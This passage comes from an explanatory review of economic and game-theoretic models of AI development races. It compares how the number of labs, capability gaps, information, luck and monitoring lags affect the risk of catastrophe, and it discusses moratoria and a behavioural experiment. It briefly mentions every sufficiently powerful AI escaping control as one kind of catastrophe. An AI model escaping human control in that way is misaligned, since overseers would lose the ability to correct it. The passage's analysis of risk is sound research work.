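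Adding a lab raises both nr and the contest term. The prize's share π falls as more labs have businesses of their own, but n − 1 grows faster than π shrinks. The next table holds κ, B and Π constant, with Π equal to 3B.

| Labs | π | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
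| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The fifth lab adds no risk because four labs already put all their compute into capability research, except the 5% reserved for safety. With only one lab, the hurdle would be r, the same as under a common rule, and the risk would be 6%. So the first rival adds far more risk in this example than all the later ones together.

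The 75% figure for three labs is an input to Gan's model. It and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that three labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model calculates how the 75% changes when a lab leaves or joins. Gan describes all the numbers as an illustrative scenario.

These results depend heavily on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's part of the three-lab hurdle falls from 7.5% a month to about 1%, while the hazard externality stays at 0.5%. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs settle on 50%. Gan notes that surveyed AI researchers give a median risk of 5 to 10%, although that figure isn't conditional on a fast takeoff. The hurdle still rises with the number of labs in all these cases, but a higher hurdle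 means faster research only where V increases with research, and V doesn't always do so for very short takeoffs.

How much the labs race also depends on how decisive the contest is. With three labs, making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one lab does.

### If every lab adds its own danger

The main version of Gan's model keeps the industry's total hazard the same for any number of labs working at a given speed. Five labs that each spend half their compute on capability research are together as dangerous as three labs that do the same. This isolates the effect of competition on speed, but it also means a new lab adds no danger of its own.

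In an alternative version, each lab's hazard is fixed at a third of what three labs would create together, however many labs compete. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/n)π, which is 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. From the fourth lab onwards, each newcomer makes the others slow down a little, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake and the labs' own businesses a larger part, while each lab still takes the same fraction of its own hazard into account.

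Total risk is still higher with five labs than with two, even though each lab does the same amount of research. The hurdle here is the same in both cases, so each lab spends between 25% and 50% of its compute on research. Based on the risks Gan reports for those two shares, the total risk is between 51% and 60% with two labs and between 83% and 90% with five. It is higher because there are more labs where something can go wrong, not because each lab is more reckless. Gan found that total risk increased with each added lab, from one to five, but warns that this is a numerical result for these cases, not a general theorem.

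### Two competitors as the worst case

Polborn, who co-wrote the fixed-pool paper, reached a quite different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), finding that two competitors can be the worst number to have.

Each player in this model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits them all. Polborn's example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a parameter α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology.

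The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. A player that is stricter than the least careful one makes nobody safer and lowers its own chance of winning, so it relaxes its restrictions to match. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The player that values the prize most limits how careful they can all be.

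Let v be the value of the prize to that player, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the odds of catastrophe (its probability divided by the probability of avoiding it) in the safest equilibrium are

(n − 1)αv / (n(n + v)).

With v = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 42% for two players, 39% for three, 35% for four and 32% for five. It gives zero for one player, so the arrival of a second still creates the risk.

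The risk falls after that because a small loosening gains a player less when there are more competitors. Its effect on the chance of winning is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which drops by 36% between two players and five. The player's loss in a catastrophe hardly changes, going from 1.05 to 1.02. That loss is the sum of its survival, worth 1, and its expected share of the prize, worth v/n.

Polborn shows that this holds for any v up to 1. The condition seems mild, since a player with v = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and causing a catastrophe. At v = 2, three players would be worse than two. A more serious weakness is that complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, whatever the number of players, and it is the only one when α is high enough. Polborn points out that only the safest equilibrium would survive if the players moved one after another, which real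 labs don't do.

In this model, a cautious newcomer lowers the risk in the safest equilibrium only because it adds a player. Its caution has no effect, because it relaxes its restrictions to match the other players. A newcomer that wanted the prize more than anyone else would raise v, which could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra player.

### Why the two results differ

Gan and Polborn reach different conclusions, but in both models a small push for speed or power raises a competitor's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of competitors. The incentive to push therefore shrinks as the field grows. The models differ in how much of the danger each competitor counts as its own. In Gan's main version, a lab is responsible for 1/n of the hazard, and this share shrinks faster than the incentive does. In Polborn's model, any one of the leading players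 can cause the whole catastrophe alone, so adding rivals barely weakens its reason to avoid the danger.

Gan's alternative version also keeps each lab's responsibility constant, and its labs also eventually slow down as more join. The total risk still rises because separate hazards add up. Polborn's model has only one threshold for everyone, so five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one.

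Which assumption is more realistic depends on the kind of catastrophe. If every sufficiently powerful AI would escape control in the same way, the labs are all approaching the same threshold, and Polborn's assumption fits. If a catastrophe is more likely to come from a botched test or a careless release at one particular company, each new lab adds another chance of one. AI development probably involves both kinds of danger, and the second is enough for an extra lab to raise the overall risk even if its arrival makes the others slightly more careful.

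*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the opposite case, in which each firm pays for its own accidents. Firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, buy a language model from one provider and compete to sell products built on it. The paper is about lower-impact errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. An accident raises the costs of the firm that has it, so a safer firm takes business from its competitors. Tsoy found that this competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, though the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

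When more firms compete, each has a stronger reason to be safer than its rivals but fewer sales to protect. If the products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a firm with one competitor gains 1.33 times as much from lowering its own accident costs alone as it would if both firms lowered theirs. With five firms, the ratio is 2.33. But at the same level of costs, a firm's gain from lowering its own costs is about a third smaller with five firms than with two. So even for ordinary harms, adding competitors doesn't necessarily make each firm work harder on safety.

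### Can many firms stop together?

In all these models the labs choose once, without seeing what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found that when firms can watch each other, having more of them does not by itself prevent them from stopping a race. In their model, two firms advance at the same pace until each stops for good, and the danger depends on the more advanced one. At some level of technology, a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that level.

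The same argument works for any number of firms. The last firm still running would have no reason to go further, so it would stop. The second-to-last firm therefore knows that if it stops, the last one will too. Repeating this step extends the argument to every firm in the race.

The conclusion depends on every firm immediately seeing when another stops and trusting the others to be rational. In the two-firm version, if each firm has too little trust in the other's rationality, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. With more competitors, each firm has more rivals to monitor and more reasons for doubt, so the conclusion is probably less likely to hold with ten firms than with two.

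### Does a new lab divide the pool or enlarge it?

Suppose three labs have 100 units of compute each when a fourth one opens. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* keeps the total at 300 in its experiment, so each of the four labs has 75. In Gan's experiment, the new lab brings another 100, raising the total to 400.

Gan's formulas suggest that dividing the existing compute among four labs is only slightly safer than having the fourth lab bring its own. A lab's pace of progress depends on how much compute it spends on research, so a lab with less compute can make up for it by spending a larger share. With three labs, each spends 50 of its 100 units. With four labs sharing the same 300 units, each wants to spend the maximum of 95%, or about 71 of its 75 units. The takeoff period would last about 16 months and the risk would be about 79%, compared with 81% if the fourth lab had brought its own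 compute.

This calculation probably makes the divided pool look too safe. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so a lab that loses a quarter of its compute learns as much about safety as before. The compute for extra capability research is taken entirely from serving customers, whereas in the fixed-pool paper it is taken from safety.

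A real newcomer both divides the existing pool of resources and adds to it. Anthropic, for example, began with people who were already working on AI at OpenAI. The pool grows when a lab attracts investors who would not have backed an incumbent, or when its orders lead suppliers to make more chips. The supply of chips and experienced researchers can't change much within a few months, so it is reasonable to treat the pool as fixed in a lab's early days. Over several years, Gan's assumption is likely to be closer. Founders may argue that their staff would have been building AI elsewhere anyway, but that argument is weaker after they have raised billions of dollars in new money.

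## Capability gaps and what competitors know about each other

A newcomer with plenty of compute may still trail far behind the leading lab, or it may nearly match it. If labs can see each other's capabilities, the size of this gap can matter more than the number of labs.

### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

In the precipice model with public information, the second team limits the leader's safety to ∆/e, the leader's lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.25 reduces the risk to 50%, and a lead of 0.5 removes it. The leader's own capability makes no difference, so two teams with capabilities of 9.9 and 9.8 are as dangerous as two teams at 0.2 and 0.1.

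The average lead is µ/(n + 1) because n random draws divide the range from 0 to µ into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. The next table shows how the average lead shrinks as teams join when µ = 1.

| Teams | Average gap | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

The effect of a single newcomer can differ a lot from these averages. Suppose a third team joins two others and draws its capability from the same range. It is equally likely to come first, second or third. If it comes third, the gap stays the same, and if it comes second, the gap always narrows. If it comes first, the gap is equally likely to narrow or widen. So the newcomer narrows the gap half the time, leaves it unchanged a third of the time, and widens it one time in six.

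A wide gap makes the race safe only if the trailing team gives up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A large lead gives little protection against a hostile trailing team that can use its own unsafe system without winning first.

### Why knowing less can be safer

In the race worked by hand earlier, the danger grew as the two teams learned more about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that, on average, races are also safest when teams know neither. They describe this as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for knowledge that can cause harm.

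A team that doesn't know any team's capabilities, including its own, has to treat itself as average, so it has something to lose by making its AI less safe. A weak team that learns its own capabilities no longer has that reason to be careful. When all teams' capabilities are public, the second-place team also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to overtake the leader.

Whether private or public information is worse depends on enmity and µ. With private information, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means that all the teams must be weak. With public information, a disaster is likely if the top two teams are close. As µ grows, it becomes rare for all the teams to be weak much faster than it becomes rare for the top two to be close. With n teams, the private-information risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, and the public-information risk only in proportion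 to 1/µ. With two teams and full enmity, raising µ from 10 to 20 cuts the private-information risk from 1.3% to 0.3% and the public-information risk from 9.7% to 4.9%.

At low µ and low enmity, the order is reversed. Weak teams are then common, and they take risks even though they hardly mind losing, because they don't know whether a rival is stronger. Public information tells them, and the leader needs only a small lead to be safe. The 2013 formulas give these crossover points for two teams:

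| Enmity | Public information is riskier than private when µ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

For enmity (e) up to about 0.62, the crossover is at µ = ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square, which would put the crossover at µ = 2.42 when e = 0.5. That can't be right, because at µ = 2 the risk is already higher with public information (23%) than with private (19%).

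Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They doubt that anyone has much control over this. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements between teams require.

### How much luck decides the race

All of these comparisons assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that rule with a contest function that leaves room for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two teams' scores, capability minus safety, then

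probability that team 1 wins = 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, a competitor with even the smallest lead becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

| Lead in score | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

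Decisiveness is low when researchers must search widely for an approach that works, and high when they are refining an existing technology. It can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first.

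We can use the contest function to see what luck does to the gap mechanism. Suppose both teams know everything and enmity is 1, so that a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning, P, times its safety, s. A small cut of ε in safety raises P by mP(1 − P)ε, and this is worth mP(1 − P)sε to the team. The cut also makes its AI less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs Pε. The two are equal when

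s = 1/(m(1 − P)),

with the usual ceiling of 1. Two level teams each have P = 1/2, so each chooses s = 2/m. Solving the same condition for teams that are further apart gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Capability gap | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 57% | 68% | 60% |
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 14% | 0% |

Luck reduces risk most when teams are level, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. When the gap is wide, the laggard takes less care than the leader and now sometimes wins, so a gap of 1 no longer makes the race completely safe. This risk falls again only when luck plays a large part, because both teams then take enough care.

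### When learning about a rival calms the race

Learning a rival's capability can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Two teams compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the larger effect depends on decisiveness. Public information is usually safer than private information when luck matters a lot, and can be more dangerous when luck matters little.

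In their main example, where µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% with either private or public information. In the version with luck, public information is more dangerous when m is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous when m is below that. As the race becomes less decisive, close rivals who know each other's capability quickly raise their safety levels again, since a tiny lead is no longer worth much. Teams that know only their own capability react more slowly. Many of the weak ones keep taking risks, and luck lets them win more often.

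The older ranking thus holds only if the race is decisive and µ is high enough for the level of enmity. But m = 6 is not a very extreme value. At that level, a team that drops all precautions beats an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8% of the time. If skipping safety work gives a lab a smaller advantage than this, the results favour openness about capabilities over secrecy. The 2013 finding that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information holds at every level of decisiveness.

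Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have calmed that race. The Sputnik launch of 1957, however, intensified the space race by revealing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite project.

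These cases are weaker evidence than the mathematics. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, four years after discovering its lead, so a mistaken belief about Soviet strength can't explain the whole build-up. Both cases also show governments speeding up, which doesn't necessarily mean that engineers took less care.

AI labs fall between the private and public cases. They publish test results for the models they release, but rivals have to guess the capabilities of those still in development. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hyping progress as rapid and certain can add to the danger, because developers who believe a race is decisive will act as if it is.

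### When would self-interest favour a moratorium?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Critics replied that any country that stopped would give its rival the lead. Roussel and colleagues built their two-state model to test whether stopping is necessarily against a state's interest.

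Compared with a fully safe pause, racing adds 0.15 to a state's score and carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. After rescaling the payoffs as we did for the precipice model, enmity is W/(1 + C), which equals W if a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on technological uncertainty, σ, with the same formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues' if m = 1/σ.

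When two equally capable states, A and B, have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, A can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while B pauses. But each of A's wins then carries a 15% risk of losing both the prize and C. The two effects balance at C = 1.6. If C is higher, neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause.

If B is already racing, C must be much higher, above 8.9, for pausing to be worthwhile for A. This corresponds to enmity of about 0.1. Pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because B then wins most of the time, and it reduces A's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states may either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

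The authors' threshold formulas give the following ranges of C for other gaps, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.4 | never | never | below 4.1 | above 4.1 |

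A mutual pause becomes possible at a lower C when the states are level than when one leads, since neither is desperate to catch up. But a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome at a lower C when one state has a moderate lead. The frontrunner is then willing to pause whatever its rival does, so the laggard no longer has to fear being the only one to stop. If the lead grows further, the laggard has less to lose by gambling, so C must be slightly higher to deter it.

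A moratorium is easier when luck plays a larger role or the winner's advantage is smaller. For two equally capable states, doubling σ to 0.2 makes a mutual pause possible from C = 0.8 and the only stable outcome from C = 2.2. Lowering W to 0.7 instead puts these thresholds at 0.8 and 5.9.

The model makes stopping look more attractive than it probably is. If both states pause, one still wins, and its system is perfectly safe. A pause here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, and the model includes no loss from delayed benefits. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model someone always builds it, and σ affects only who wins.

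Nobody has measured C either. The paper argues that governments' estimates of it are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not whether any government would put C above 1.6 or 8.9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the institute that called for the ban.

The paper also conjectures, citing the 2013 result, that a moratorium would be easier if states knew less about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings give a reason to doubt this. At σ = 0.2, m is 5, a level at which private information is the more dangerous kind in their main example.

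### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people behave when they can see whether they are ahead. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Many of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played as a company in the two-player race outlined earlier, and after every round saw both players' choices, progress and accumulated risk.

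In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tying player who had a setback lost everything from the task. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for that player's group.

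| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found almost no difference between them. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.03, so the averages differed by 3% of a standard deviation. Comparing the 10% group with the other two gives small to moderate effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. But the researchers added that group later and drew it from a different mix of people. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

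The payoffs may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed so little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player in a nine-round game can win with a single Unsafe move. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The player's expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying. The game is a fully decisive race with public information, and the precipice model also predicts the most pressure on close rivals under those conditions.

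The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead.

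The response to a rival's Unsafe move was much stronger. In the simpler analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The findings on position and imitation were both exploratory and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Unlike a volunteer playing for a few pounds for about 20 minutes, a company has a board, investors, regulators and a reputation to protect, and its accidents can hurt others. The experiment still suggests that some of the pressure to match a rival comes from ordinary human reactions, which people who run companies presumably share. But it can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices, because every participant had exactly one rival. To test that, the researchers would have to compare these pairs with people who play alone or against several opponents.

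## Races that unfold over time: leaders, followers and pauses

In most of the models so far, labs cannot watch their rivals and change speed in response. Two labs that can do so can each hold back as long as the other does, without a contract. Models with this kind of timing also cast doubt on the precipice model's result that a large lead makes the leader more careful.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

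In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. A firm that spends two years at full speed and one year paused therefore gains 2 units. The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. Since g is less than 1, the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than the threshold.

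The hazard depends only on the more capable firm. When that firm passes the threshold, the hazard can jump from zero, grow with the firm's distance above the threshold, or both. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because the firm's system stays above the threshold until safety catches up. If g is 0.5, a firm that is one year of full-speed work above the threshold has to pause for two years.

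Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, a firm earns exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm advancing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of α a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of β a year. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

As an invented example, let α be 40%, β 30%, g 0.5 and the discount rate 20% a year. The firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both move at the threshold speed. The hazard is constant above that speed and zero otherwise.

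### The racing profile and the pacing profile

A profile specifies what each firm does in every situation they could reach. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens.

In the pacing profile, two equally capable firms race until they reach the threshold, then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race forever.

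When one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The follower's racing adds no danger, since only the leader's capability affects the hazard. The leader chooses its best response to a racing follower, which may be to slow down at once, to race a little further and then pause, or never to slow down. If the follower catches up, the two then behave as equals.

### What a firm gains and risks by racing

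Suppose both firms are exactly on the threshold and one of them starts to race. Its rival sees this and races too, so the first firm never builds a lead. It gains 5 percentage points of profit growth a year and exposes itself to the hazard. Racing therefore pays if the hazard is below 5% a year. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

A leader has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, it gives up (1 − g)α, or 20 points of growth a year, and its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. It slows down only if the hazard is above 20% a year, the upper cutoff. The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, the benefit a firm gets when its rival slows down too.

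The next table shows what each course is worth, as a multiple of a firm's current annual profit. The fourth column is for the case where the leader is so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 7.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
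| 25% a year | 2.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same to the firm. It is an average of the hazards along the racing path, weighted towards the years that contribute most to expected profit.

A "low" hazard in this model can still be very dangerous. A hazard of 3% a year means a 26% chance of disaster within ten years of racing, yet firms that count only their own profits still prefer to race.

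In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can make it happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is on the threshold and slightly ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, per unit of its current profit. If it slows down until the follower catches up and both firms then race, it gets 0.340. By the same formulas, it would get 0.370 if both firms paced after drawing level. So whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do a few months or years later.

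The theorem compares only these two profiles, and firms can cooperate in more dangerous ways. In part of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh found an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they go above the threshold. The conditions for this equilibrium hold in the 10% row of the table. The extra profit probably depends heavily on the assumption that profit grows exponentially with a lead, but the equilibrium shows that two firms can restrain each other without making anyone safe.

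### When the leader won't wait

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms that start above the threshold may never slow down. In the example, two equally advanced firms above the threshold will pause for up to 2.3 years at a hazard of 10%, and up to 4.3 years at 25%. During the pause, their profits stand still and the hazard continues. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they prefer to race forever. Firms may therefore reject a call for restraint that they would have accepted earlier.

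A large lead causes a similar problem. At a hazard of 10%, a leader on the threshold slows down only if its lead is less than about 1.2 years of full-speed work, which the follower can make up in 2.3 years. With a bigger lead, it keeps racing because the lead brings in money every year and slowing down would sacrifice some of that income. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough for a leader on the threshold to slow down however far ahead it is. In the precipice model, by contrast, only finishing first matters, so a wide gap lets the leader spend more on safety without losing.

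Firms tolerate the wait only because safety eventually catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a danger that never fades, even after everyone has stopped. In that case, a firm gains nothing by stopping unless going further would make the hazard worse. A severe but constant hazard can't stop the race, and a higher background hazard prolongs it, because firms have less future profit to protect.

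### Faster safety progress and more patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 20% to 2% and 8%. A hazard of 10% is now high enough to rule out the racing profile.

A faster-moving threshold also has an opposing effect. It keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous if the hazard grows with distance. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the first effect in their model, where each further step from the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before. But if the hazard is proportional to distance, the racing equilibrium can persist even when the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms can.

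Firms that discount the future heavily are more inclined to race, because they give little weight to the late years of a race, when firms are far above the threshold and the hazard is highest. With the constant hazard in the table, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

### When rivals can't see inside the lab

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. The rival sees a system only when it is deployed, and only deployed systems earn profits or create danger.

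A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret. With a lag of one year and g at 0.5, it gains half a year of full-speed work before its rival finds out. If both race from then on, the first firm keeps that lead for as long as the firms survive. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting. The formulas give the following limits for the invented example.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
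|---|---|
| 5% a year or less | None |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 8% | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 2.4 years |
| 15% | 5.9 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

A short delay matters most when the hazard is just above the lower cutoff. At high hazards, secrecy hardly matters, because a lead isn't worth the danger that comes with it. Racing is also an equilibrium for two level firms, however long the delay. If one slows down alone, the other still sets the hazard, so the slower firm loses profit without becoming any safer.

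Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before deployment. In this model, earlier information never hurts.

*Racing to Ruin* shows how better monitoring can do harm when trust is low. In its model, firms can't restart once they have stopped, and each suspects that its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. Two rational firms might agree to stop at the same moment. But if news travels fast, each can carry on with little loss until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails because both wait. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If time is measured in years, stopping together works when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. When the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, the firms always race.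 Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. This level of distrust is extreme, but the example suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could backfire between firms that deeply distrust each other.

### When a laggard gambles

Followers in the pacing profile are harmless because their systems are less capable than the leader's. This may not hold if a follower deploys a system it doesn't understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from November 2022 by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that must decide when to use a risky technology.

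Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up in every period. It can wait or try to use any version of the technology up to its own level. The version at the limit of its knowledge is the most powerful one available, but also the most dangerous. At level 3, though, the technology is perfectly safe and always works. The first state to use the technology successfully wins. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which again represents their enmity.

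In one of the paper's examples, an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and an attempt one level lower has a 1% chance. Suppose each attempt at a level-1 version has a 14% chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. A laggard at level 1 then has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of victory. A leader at level 2 who attempts the same version has a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of victory.

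If the laggard keeps trying until one of its attempts settles the race, the result is a disaster 79% of the time. If it waits, it will probably lose, so it gambles only when its enmity is high enough that losing seems at least about 79% as bad as a disaster. If the weak version had only a 12% chance of settling the race, that threshold would rise to about 92%, so the gamble makes sense only for a laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable.

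The next table compares a race between two states at level 2 with a race between a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. Each state has a 1% chance of moving up a level in any period. The probabilities in the table cover the whole race.

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk if the states are level | Risk if one is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 6.8% | 6.7% |
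| 0.9 | Uses its risky version | 6.8% | 41% |

At low enmity, both states wait for the perfectly safe version. At moderate enmity, the leader uses a version it understands well, and a laggard that catches up does the same, which makes the race slightly more dangerous. At high enmity, the laggard is much more dangerous while it is behind. If it catches up, it can take much less risk and still have the same chance of settling the race.

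The risk of disaster can therefore rise and then fall as a hostile laggard improves. At first the laggard is too weak to try. Then it becomes strong enough to gamble, and later it knows enough to compete more safely. The leader may also take more risk during the middle stage, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster.

These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states could do worse. The model also assumes that a perfectly safe version exists, although similar patterns appeared without that assumption. The authors warn against trying to manage the gap by helping one side, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may work better.

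### What a third, cautious lab would change

Neither paper models a third lab that is more cautious than the others. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms with identical preferences. *Safety Not Guaranteed* extends its model to three or more players, but they all share the same attitude to disaster and defeat. What follows is therefore an extrapolation.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cautious lab that stays behind the leader can't change the hazard directly, however safe its own systems are. Suppose it always keeps to the safety threshold and takes customers from the other two firms. It then reduces their profits at the same rate whether they race or pace, which has the same effect on their choices as a higher discount rate. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs don't move. If the hazard grows with distance, the other firms become slightly more inclined to race, because they expect less profit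 in the later, more dangerous years.

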